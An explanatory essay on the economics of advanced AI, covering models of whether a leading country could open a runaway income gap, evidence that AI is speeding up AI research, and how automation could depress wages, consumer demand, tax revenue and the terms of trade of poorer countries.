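This is the hardware-reinvestment route, in which a chip shortage protects the leader because only the leader can afford to relieve it. This condition is usually the harder one to meet. Sytsma allows ρ up to 1 but μ only up to 0.1.

In Sytsma's illustrative "development flywheel" case, all three λs are −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.9, and μ is 0.1. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.81, well above the threshold of 0.04, and the gaps would double about once a year. At that speed, deployment would soon outpace hardware. The second condition also holds, at 0.09 against a threshold of 0.02, so the gaps would keep growing, but they would take about four and a half years to double. Because the gaps are logarithmic, each doubling squares the ratio between the two countries' incomes. A leader that started with twice the follower's income would have four times as much after four and a half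 years, 16 times after nine, and 256 times after thirteen and a half.

In the "stable gap" case, λs is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. This case too would diverge if hardware were plentiful, since βρ (0.08) is greater than λs² (0.0225). Scarce hardware prevents this because βμ is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.015. The gap then closes by only about 2 per cent a year, which the follower might hardly notice.

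With the other values unchanged, a small increase in μ, to just above about 0.064, makes the stable gap start to grow. Sytsma chose the range of μ to correspond to spending between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure, so this increase is roughly equivalent to raising spending from 5 per cent of GDP to 6.5 per cent.

Actual spending was far lower when Sytsma set these ranges. In late 2025, cloud infrastructure spending was about $410 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of world output. Even if β is 1, the highest value Sytsma allows, a country with the λs of the stable gap scenario would have to spend about 2 per cent of its GDP on AI infrastructure before its lead became self-reinforcing in this way. The hardware route therefore requires an investment boom several times larger than the one in 2025, unless followers catch up much more slowly than they do in that scenario.

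### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of λz, λh, β and ρ. Sytsma based the range for λz on how fast people adopted smartphones, and for λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. β and ρ had no precedent, so Sytsma let each range from 0 to 1. Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of the values at random and varying the length of the head start and the speed of investment.

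The economies converged in about 21 per cent of the runs. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's in 2,024 runs, just over half. If the follower's economy stood still, the leader would have to grow by about 26 per cent a year for two decades to open that gap. The remaining 28 per cent of runs were unstable in the mathematical sense, but the leader ended up only about 30 per cent richer on average, a gap also found between rich countries today.

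Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had an intelligence explosion (a positive λx). Hardware reinvestment produced the gap in 80 of the other 82 runs, and the flywheel alone produced it in two. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone because a hardware shortage usually limits deployment before the gap becomes extreme. Runs with an intelligence explosion typically took about ten years to reach a hundredfold gap, and the fastest took about three. The median for runs without one was 14.5 years.

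Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is above zero. This choice of range produced an intelligence explosion in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Within the ranges used, any positive λx makes the gaps grow, whatever the other values are. The results therefore don't show that a hundredfold gap has a 50 per cent chance of happening.

Nearly 80 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, about 5 per cent did, and more than half converged. Someone who accepts Sytsma's other ranges but gives an intelligence explosion only a one in ten chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent.

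The top of the range for λx comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma took an estimate that AI software would improve three to six times as fast once AI did the research, and picked a factor of four. Sytsma then assumed that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying, which gives about 0.5. This formula produces a positive λx for any speed-up, so it cannot show whether copying outweighs the speed-up, and the outcome depends mostly on that.

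In runs with a two-year head start, an average draw gives the leader about seven times the follower's income before any feedback or catching up. When investment was fast, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. It made almost no difference to how many runs converged.

### Responding after the gap has opened

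Sytsma next took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and data-centre construction. The other, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy. Sytsma tested each response at three strengths.

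| Follower's response at a fivefold gap | Avoided a hundredfold gap, with an explosion | Avoided a hundredfold gap, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial usually works when the lead comes from accumulated hardware, because it breaks the loop in several places. Even where it failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by almost seven years on average, compared with 1.3 years in runs with an explosion. These percentages are less reliable for the runs without an explosion, because there were only about 80 of them.

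Strong denial does poorly against an explosion because it lowers λx by only 0.06, while the explosive draws of λx go up to 0.5. Only about one explosive draw in eight was low enough for the policy to make it negative. Sytsma showed that a policy of this size is too weak for most explosions. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 might do much better, but a government would first have to find one.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an explosion, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it started early and much less often if it started later. It fits the runs without an explosion less well, because strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points and, at a fivefold gap, succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

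Acting early is also difficult, because a follower cannot easily tell which kind of lead it is facing. In Sytsma's illustrative cases, the gap that later explodes and the gap that later disappears follow the same path until the head start ends. A government that responds to every early lead with sanctions will often be attacking a lead that would have faded by itself, and the leader may retaliate. (Offers that might end a race are a different approach, which a later section covers.)

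Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. If the United States leads, the follower is China. Because American companies design most of the advanced chips, China would have much less to withhold than the follower in Sytsma's test. American export controls involve a leader restricting a follower, which Sytsma did not test.

### The assumptions behind the model

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so an economy can keep adding AI workers without running short of people. An appendix relaxes this assumption. Extra AI then raises output by less while human labour still matters, but this effect fades as AI comes to do most of the work, and a decisive advantage remains possible.

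That reassurance depends on AI and people being fairly good substitutes. Suppose AI already supplies nine times as much labour as people do. With perfect substitution, 10 per cent more AI adds about 9 per cent to effective labour. If the two are strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the same increase adds only about 1 per cent, because people are the bottleneck. A surgeon who has to be in the operating theatre cannot treat many more patients just because the paperwork takes no time. Adding more AI then makes matters no better, and a lead in deployment brings very little extra income.

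The equations are also linear, with values that never change. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's technology catches up at the same proportional rate as one that is slightly behind, although it has far more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever. The lead is therefore permanent only as long as the forces in the equations stay as they are, and Sytsma says that in reality they can shift.

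The model also leaves out trade and alliances. It assumes that the follower's firms cannot rent the leader's AI and that no third country can sell the follower chips or help build them. In practice, renting would close much of the deployment gap, although the follower would have to pay for it. But trade could also hurt the follower, as Sytsma points out, by reducing its reason to develop its own AI.

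The model also leaves out population and measures the income gap per person. A country of ten million people with five times China's income per person would still have a much smaller economy than China, and could not outspend it on data centres. The model is of some use for two blocs of similar size, but applying it to a small country with an excellent laboratory would be a mistake.

Sytsma tracks the gap between leader and follower, not the follower's own income. A follower could grow at 3 per cent a year throughout and still end up with a hundredth of the leader's income, so a decisive advantage need not destabilise the follower's economy.

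### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson's argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) centres on the size of a country's economy, measured by total output. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But once AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output, so growth might speed up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

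Suppose, for example, that one economy starts with an output of 60 and a growth rate of 6 per cent a year, another starts with an output of 40 and a growth rate of 4 per cent, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. After 15 years the first has an output of 600 and the second 100. The first economy has gone from one and a half times the size of the second to six times its size, although both follow the same rule.

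Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to succeed alone. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

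But no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would return to its earlier output in under two years if its economy doubled every year. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

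Davidson also considers whether a bloc could hold together. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who see this coming might refuse to join. Davidson suggests a shared ideology could keep a bloc of allies together, and a single country has a government to stop part of it from breaking away.

### Whether technology would spread too fast

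Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to invent each technology, whereas followers can take apart its phones and robots or distil its models. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technology.

If the United States led in AI, its own companies would help other countries catch up. AI that can do mental but not physical work is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers. The resulting robots would be built in Germany, and so would the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that are profitable for its own companies.

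Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls to shut out authoritarian countries. It could also come from a small group that takes over a government and wants dominance for its own sake.

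Copying might be too slow to matter. If the leader's AI does years of research in a few months, a robot would be obsolete by the time engineers elsewhere had learned to make it. Followers could use their own AI to help them copy, but its usefulness would depend on how far it trailed the leader's. Today's lag of a few months would leave them able to copy well, but in an intelligence explosion the same lag could mean a huge difference in ability.

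Davidson's objection affects some parts of Sytsma's model more than others. If followers copy technology faster than the leader can improve it, λx is negative, and the cause of 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps disappears. The hardware route still works when λx is negative, and chips and power stations are harder to copy than ideas. But if the leader's companies build their data centres abroad and sell to everyone, the gaps in hardware and deployment shrink too.

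Even a dominant country would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its position permanent by first claiming resources that nobody owns, above all solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the earth. This is much more speculative than the rest of the argument because it depends on other countries letting it happen.

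Davidson also thinks it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion of machines that could double their own number every month, it would pass that total in nine months. Davidson estimated that just after AGI, doubling would take about a year, in which case the company would need nearly nine years. Davidson later thought faster doubling was more likely if an explosion in AI software came first.

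### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

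The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

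METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

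Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the information could speed up other developers. This is a small example of a leader slowing the spread of technology without a government order.

The acceleration is also hard to see from public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models could also be explained by a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise unchanged progress. That explanation no longer fits once unreleased models are included. A foreign government watching only public releases would therefore be late to notice a change of pace, making it harder for a follower to respond as early as it needs to.

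METR's finding makes a positive λx more plausible than it was a year ago, but it measures one company's speed, while λx describes a gap between two economies after copying. If Chinese developers are getting a similar boost from their own AI, both sides have sped up. A doubling of speed is also not an explosion, which would require each improvement to speed up the next by enough to make up for research getting harder.

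Even if leaders and followers speed up equally, the gap in ability can widen. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. If progress is now twice as fast, that lag means missing as much progress as eight months used to bring. Followers would have to halve their lag to stay equally close in ability, and the published measurements show no clear sign that they have.

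## Falling wages, narrow ownership and weak demand

A country can lead the world in AI while most of its people lose income. If money that used to go to wages goes to the AI's owners, and they spend less of it than workers did, businesses may struggle to sell what the AI produces. This kind of slump would occur only if wages fell, few people owned the AI, and nothing else replaced the lost spending.

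### Why wages can rise and then collapse

Automation can raise or lower wages. An insurance office, for example, might put every claim through ten steps. If software takes over two of them, the staff can concentrate on the other eight and process more claims, so an hour of their time is worth more. If software takes over nine, the whole staff competes to do the one remaining step, and their time is worth very little.

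*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the whole economy by dividing work into tiny tasks and ranking them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is of limited use without more of the others.

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. If general productivity is 1 and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the value in Korinek and Suh's simulations, their equations become:

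output Y = 1 ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

wage = (1 − Φ)² × Y² ÷ L²

Here is what they give for an economy with ten units of capital and one of labour:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |

Output keeps growing, but the wage peaks when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks and then falls by three-quarters by the time they can do 90 per cent. Just above 90 per cent, the wage reaches 1 and stays there, because a worker's labour is then worth exactly as much as a machine's.

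The table holds capital fixed. In practice, high profits pay for more machines, which makes people scarce again in the tasks that only they can do. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and this build-up of capital. Labour keeps its advantage as long as the ratio of capital to labour (K/L) is greater than Φ ÷ (1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, that takes more than nine units of capital for each unit of labour. At 99 per cent it takes more than 99, and at 100 per cent no amount is enough.

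Wages therefore depend heavily on the speed of automation. In the business-as-usual simulation, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and output and wages both keep rising. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse and only start to recover around year nine, long after unemployment insurance would normally have run out.

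Other assumptions can change these results. If a tenth of national income goes to scarce materials such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If society reserves enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people, wages can keep growing even if machines could do all work.

Korinek and Suh model an economy with one representative household, which receives all wages and profits and gets richer even as wages collapse. Their model shows how pay could fall, but whether that leads to hardship and weak demand depends on who owns the machines.

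### Work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks further ahead to an economy that has AGI and ever more compute. The cost of the compute that could do a person's work then caps that person's wage. If $20 of compute can do an hour of a translator's work, nobody will pay a translator more than $20 an hour. People can still find jobs, because compute is scarce and has other uses. But compute keeps growing while the number of people does not, so labour's share of income tends towards zero.

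Labour's share of income could take decades to fall below 1 per cent. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and puts the equivalent for one person's work at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. If AI needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work, the share would fall that far only once the world had a million to a billion times today's computing power. That would take 20 to 30 years if computing power doubled every year, or less if AI became more efficient.

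Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages. If some workers set up a zone without AGI and carried on as before, they would earn what they used to earn. In a competitive market, employers outside the zone would have to pay at least that much, so total wages would not fall below their level before AGI.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce things, since the zone would have to bid against data centres for land and energy. Even if the argument holds, wages could fall very far from current levels without dropping below Restrepo's floor. Restrepo's economy begins with no compute or other capital, so the floor is what workers earn by making everything unaided. Today's workers earn more because they have machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals what people would produce unaided, which in the table is less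 than a quarter of the peak.

The floor also applies to workers as a group. If a shortage of compute slows automation, workers have time to move to other tasks, and total wages rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each advance takes effect at once, and workers who lose their last remaining task to AI take a sudden pay cut.

### Who would receive the profits

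Most people own little of the capital that would earn more. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated machines, there were too few workers to use them all, so returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

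The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

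Trammell and Patel expect the actual outcome to be more unequal than that. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, and one family reinvests 80 per cent of its income while another reinvests 40 per cent. Their fortunes would grow by 16 and 8 per cent a year, so the ratio between them would double about every ten years.

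The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the essay conflates several issues, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays taxes. The first matters most here. Trammell and Patel themselves accept that the labour share could even rise if some important work still needs people.

### From lower wages to weaker spending

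The effect on demand is easiest to see in an illustration with invented numbers. Workers spend 95 per cent of their income and owners spend 40 per cent. When workers receive 60 per cent of national income, consumption as a percentage of output is:

0.95 × 60 + 0.40 × 40 = 73

If the labour share falls to 30 per cent, it becomes:

0.95 × 30 + 0.40 × 70 = 56.5

Consumption has fallen by 16.5 per cent of output, which is the income that changed hands (30 per cent of output) multiplied by the difference between the two spending rates (0.55).

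Investment, public spending and net exports made up the other 27 per cent of demand, and they now have to make up 43.5 per cent. If they don't grow, firms cannot sell everything they make, so they cut production. Incomes then fall, and consumption falls again. If output starts at 100, it stops falling at 27 ÷ 0.435, or about 62. This is a worst case because it assumes that nobody responds.

AI should also increase what the economy can produce. If output rises by 29 per cent, consumption returns to its original level, even at the lower rate. But other buyers then have to buy 56 units instead of 27, so finding buyers is still a problem.

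If the workers' households own the capital, receive the extra 30 per cent of income as dividends and spend 95 per cent of it, consumption stays at 73 per cent of output. Consumption falls to about 65 per cent if they either receive only half of that income or receive all of it but spend only 70 per cent. Pension funds are a common form of wide ownership, but a 40-year-old worker usually cannot spend the gains for at least 20 years.

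### What could replace the lost spending

Investment is the most promising replacement. The values in Korinek and Suh's simulations imply that, long after AGI, their household invests 56 per cent of output and consumes 44 per cent, yet the economy has no shortage of demand and grows by 18 per cent a year. Low consumption is therefore harmless as long as businesses want to invest everything that owners save, as they always do in the model. Real businesses might stop investing if they ran short of electricity or saw no customers for the final product. AI investment in the United States was about 2 per cent of GDP in February 2026, according to Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), and filling the gap in the illustration would take additional investment of about eight times that amount.

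Governments can support demand by spending more or sending people money. This fails if they cannot agree to act, or if lenders refuse to finance a deficit at a reasonable rate while tax revenue is falling. A country can make up for weak demand at home by exporting more, but not all countries can do this at once, because somebody has to buy the exports.

Central banks can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, but not far below zero, and commercial banks will be reluctant to lend to someone whose salary has permanently halved. Lower rates also make it cheaper for firms to buy the machines that replace people.

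Falling prices would also help, because the same wage would buy more. But they would not reduce existing debts, so a worker whose pay and living costs both halved would still owe the same amount on their mortgage.

### The fictional crisis of 2028

CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written with Alap Shah, turned this mechanism into a story that many investors read. The American research firm published it on 22 February 2026 as a memo from June 2028 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent.

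The crisis deepens as firms replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and firms with weaker sales buy more AI to cut costs. CitriniResearch gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total spending has fallen by $15 million, so weak demand does not stop the spread of AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and workers like her push down pay for other drivers. Later, software companies and homeowners start to default on their loans.

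CitriniResearch calls the AI's output "Ghost GDP", because it appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households. By the arithmetic above, a ten-point fall in the labour share would reduce consumption by 5.5 per cent of output, enough for a severe recession if no other demand replaced it. The firm adds that the top tenth of earners, many of them in the threatened jobs, account for more than half of American consumer spending. But high earners save more of their income, so each dollar of salary they lose probably reduces spending by less than the 95 cents in the illustration.

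Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the essay "spooked markets". That suggests investors were nervous, but it is very little evidence that the essay's scenario is likely.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days. It argued mainly that output cannot boom while total demand collapses, because under an accounting rule any rise in measured output must be matched by a rise in consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. It accepted that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but pointed out that they still spend, invest or pay tax on some of it. Fortune (2026) similarly objected that "Ghost GDP" assumes the lost wages disappear from the economy for good.

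Under the accounting rule, "Ghost GDP" cannot literally exist, because all output counts as bought by someone, even if it is unsold stock. The rule still allows the slump in CitriniResearch's story, because it also holds when output and demand fall together. In that story, heavy AI investment supports growth at first, but output is shrinking by the second quarter of 2027.

Citadel Securities also lists what a lasting collapse in demand would require: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in compute. The list is reasonable for a permanent slump, but a two-year slump would require less, because a government may eventually respond but do so too late for people who have lost their homes.

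Its most useful argument is that mass automation would raise the price of compute until people became cheaper than AI for some tasks. Restrepo's wage ceiling rests on the same comparison between wages and the cost of compute. How much rising compute prices would protect workers depends on how cheap AI is to begin with. CitriniResearch imagines an AI agent doing the product manager's work for $200 a month, and that price would have to rise 75-fold to match her old salary.

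Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky compared the scenario to the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. That growth continued for decades, so a falling labour share need not cause a collapse in demand.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests about the extreme case, in which AI rapidly replaces most labour. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think redistribution would then be necessary to sustain demand, and Citadel Securities expects democracies to do something similar. They disagree mostly about how likely this case is and whether governments would act in time.

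### The loss of tax revenue

Governments may have less money just when they need more. CitriniResearch describes American federal revenue as "essentially a tax on human time", because most of it comes from income and payroll taxes. In its story, federal receipts are 12 per cent below the official forecast.

Another invented example shows how the labour share alone affects tax revenue. A government collects 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of profits. With a labour share of 60 per cent, it receives 24 per cent of national output. With a labour share of 30 per cent, it receives 19.5 per cent, a fall of nearly a fifth, while more people claim benefits. Output would have to grow by 23 per cent to restore revenue. At the same tax rates, the ten-point fall in the labour share in CitriniResearch's story would reduce revenue by about 6 per cent, so about half of the revenue shortfall in that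 story would have to come from the recession.

Raising the tax on profits to 30 per cent would remove the shortfall in this example, but owners can move new investment abroad much more easily than workers can emigrate. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital more lightly than wages. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that unprecedented unemployment would require new sources of revenue, and a later section discusses these sources.

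### What happened to jobs by late 2026

So far, the clearest signs of an effect are among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than among their peers. People of this age earn a small part of all wages, so even a gap this large would barely change the national labour share.

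*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that since late 2022, French firms have reduced permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. This could happen if firms are recruiting fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff. If 10 per cent of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces half of them, it shrinks by only 5 per cent a year without dismissing anyone.

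Canada's figures are a reason for caution about blaming AI for the fall in youth hiring. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something else must explain that part of the fall, and it may explain some of the decline in exposed jobs too. The American and French studies reduce this problem by comparing exposed jobs or workers with others, but exposed occupations may differ in other ways, such as how much they over-hired during the pandemic.

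Earlier research is just as mixed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews it and cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that workers adopted chatbots quickly but that earnings and recorded hours hardly changed in the first years. Results like these are good evidence that wages had not begun to collapse, but they are much weaker evidence about what AGI would do, because they describe older and less capable AI than the agents of late 2026.

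Many leading economists take the longer-term risk seriously. On 13 July 2026 about 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned in a statement that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) quotes them as saying the economic effects could include "large-scale job displacement" as well as "major gains in living standards". They called for AI that complements people. They were warning of a possibility, and their statement is compatible with either side of the argument over CitriniResearch's scenario.

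### What concentration adds to automation

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse even though markets are perfectly competitive. Labour's share of income also goes to zero under competition in Restrepo's model. Breaking up the leading AI companies would therefore not remedy the loss of wages itself.

In the illustration, the same fall in the labour share cuts consumption by 16.5 per cent of output if a few people own the capital, but does not cut it at all if workers' households own the capital and spend the income as they spent their wages. Narrower ownership would reduce consumption further if the richest owners spend even less than 40 per cent of their income.

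Monopoly pricing of AI can protect some wages for a time, but it also withholds the lower prices that would compensate everyone else. Suppose AI can do a $50,000 job for $5,000. If many suppliers compete, the price falls to about $5,000, customers gain from cheaper products, and a person who wants to keep the job has to accept about $5,000. A monopolist could instead charge $45,000, and a person could then keep the job for slightly less than that. If the employer chooses the AI anyway, the supplier collects $40,000 of economic rent, which is income it can earn only because rivals cannot enter the market, and customers gain very little.

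The cheap open-weight models of 2026 make the competitive case more realistic for ordinary work. Competition is weaker in advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Korinek and Suh expect that owners of compute may earn very high returns until the economy has built enough of it, and ordinary returns after that. They add that this adjustment may take a long time. Until then, much of the income that used to be wages could go to the few companies that own the scarce chips and data centres, and to their shareholders, many of whom may live in another country.

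## What happens to countries that do not own frontier AI

When automation creates winners and losers in one country, its government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. This is much harder if workers in Manila lose their wages and the profits go to companies in California.

Over the past half-century, many poorer countries grew by selling goods and services that require a lot of cheap labour, such as clothes and, later, telephone support. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could take this advantage away. Some countries could then become poorer, even though the world as a whole would be richer.

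### Cheap labour and the terms of trade

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. If a country sells call-centre work at $10 an hour and buys phones at $200, it must sell 20 hours of work to buy each phone. If AI pushes the price of the work down to $8, it must sell 25 hours to buy the same phone. Everyone who lives off those exports is then poorer, even though nobody in the country has become less productive.

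In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the poorer country has only labour to sell. Rich countries combine that labour with their own and with their capital. If K is the world's capital and L its labour, then:

output Y = Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

price of labour = (1 − α) × Y ÷ L

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and automation raises it. The poorer country exports only labour, so the price of labour is also its terms of trade.

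If the world has two units of capital for each unit of labour, and automation raises capital's share of income, α, from 0.4 to 0.5, world output rises by 7 per cent but the price of labour falls by 11 per cent. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the same change raises output by 26 per cent and the price of labour by 5 per cent. Labour's share shrinks in both cases, so workers gain only if output grows enough to offset this. The model shows that workers can lose, but because its units are arbitrary, it does not show whether they would lose in today's economy.

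This is a short-run result, because new capital can raise wages again, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers gain in the long run if labour is the only thing that cannot be accumulated and long-run interest rates stay the same. Workers can lose permanently if land or minerals are also scarce, because the owners of those resources may take all the gains. Countries that export raw materials also lose if AI helps factories use less of them. China may gain, because it relies less on cheap labour than it once did.

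### Replacing 100 of wages with 20 of AI

A hypothetical firm pays its local staff 100 a year and replaces them with AI services from abroad that cost 20, saving 80. Its owners live in the country, which taxes wages at 20 per cent and profits at 25 per cent. Where the money goes depends on where the firm's customers are and whether competition forces it to cut its prices.

| Customers and prices | Who gains the 80 | Trade balance | Tax revenue | National income |
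|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, same prices | Owners, who pay 20 of it in tax | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| At home, lower prices | Local customers | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Abroad, same prices | Owners, who pay 20 of it in tax | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Abroad, lower prices | Foreign customers | −100 | −20 | −100 |

The last column shows the result with lower prices and the laid-off staff still out of work. In the bottom row, exports fall by 80 and imports rise by 20. The country would be no better off if the foreign customers cancelled the contract and bought the AI themselves, because its exports would then fall by the full 100.

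In the first three cases, the country ends up richer once the laid-off workers find jobs that together produce more than 20. Automation has usually made countries richer in this way, by freeing people for other work. In the last case, the new jobs have to produce 100 to get the country back to where it started.

The government loses 20 in taxes on wages every time, and recovers it only if the saving becomes profit that it can tax. A foreign-owned firm might report that profit in another country. The loss is also worse where few people pay payroll tax. *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the United Nations Development Programme, estimates that 88 per cent of jobs in India and close to 60 per cent in Indonesia are informal. Office jobs with foreign clients are usually formal, so they probably account for a larger share of payroll tax than of jobs.

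### The currency, the debt and the budget

Suppose a country's service exports equal 10 per cent of its output. If AI cuts those exports by a quarter and local firms start to spend 0.5 per cent of output on imported AI, the country's trade balance worsens by 3 per cent of output. It can borrow or use up its reserves for a while, but after that its currency will probably fall.

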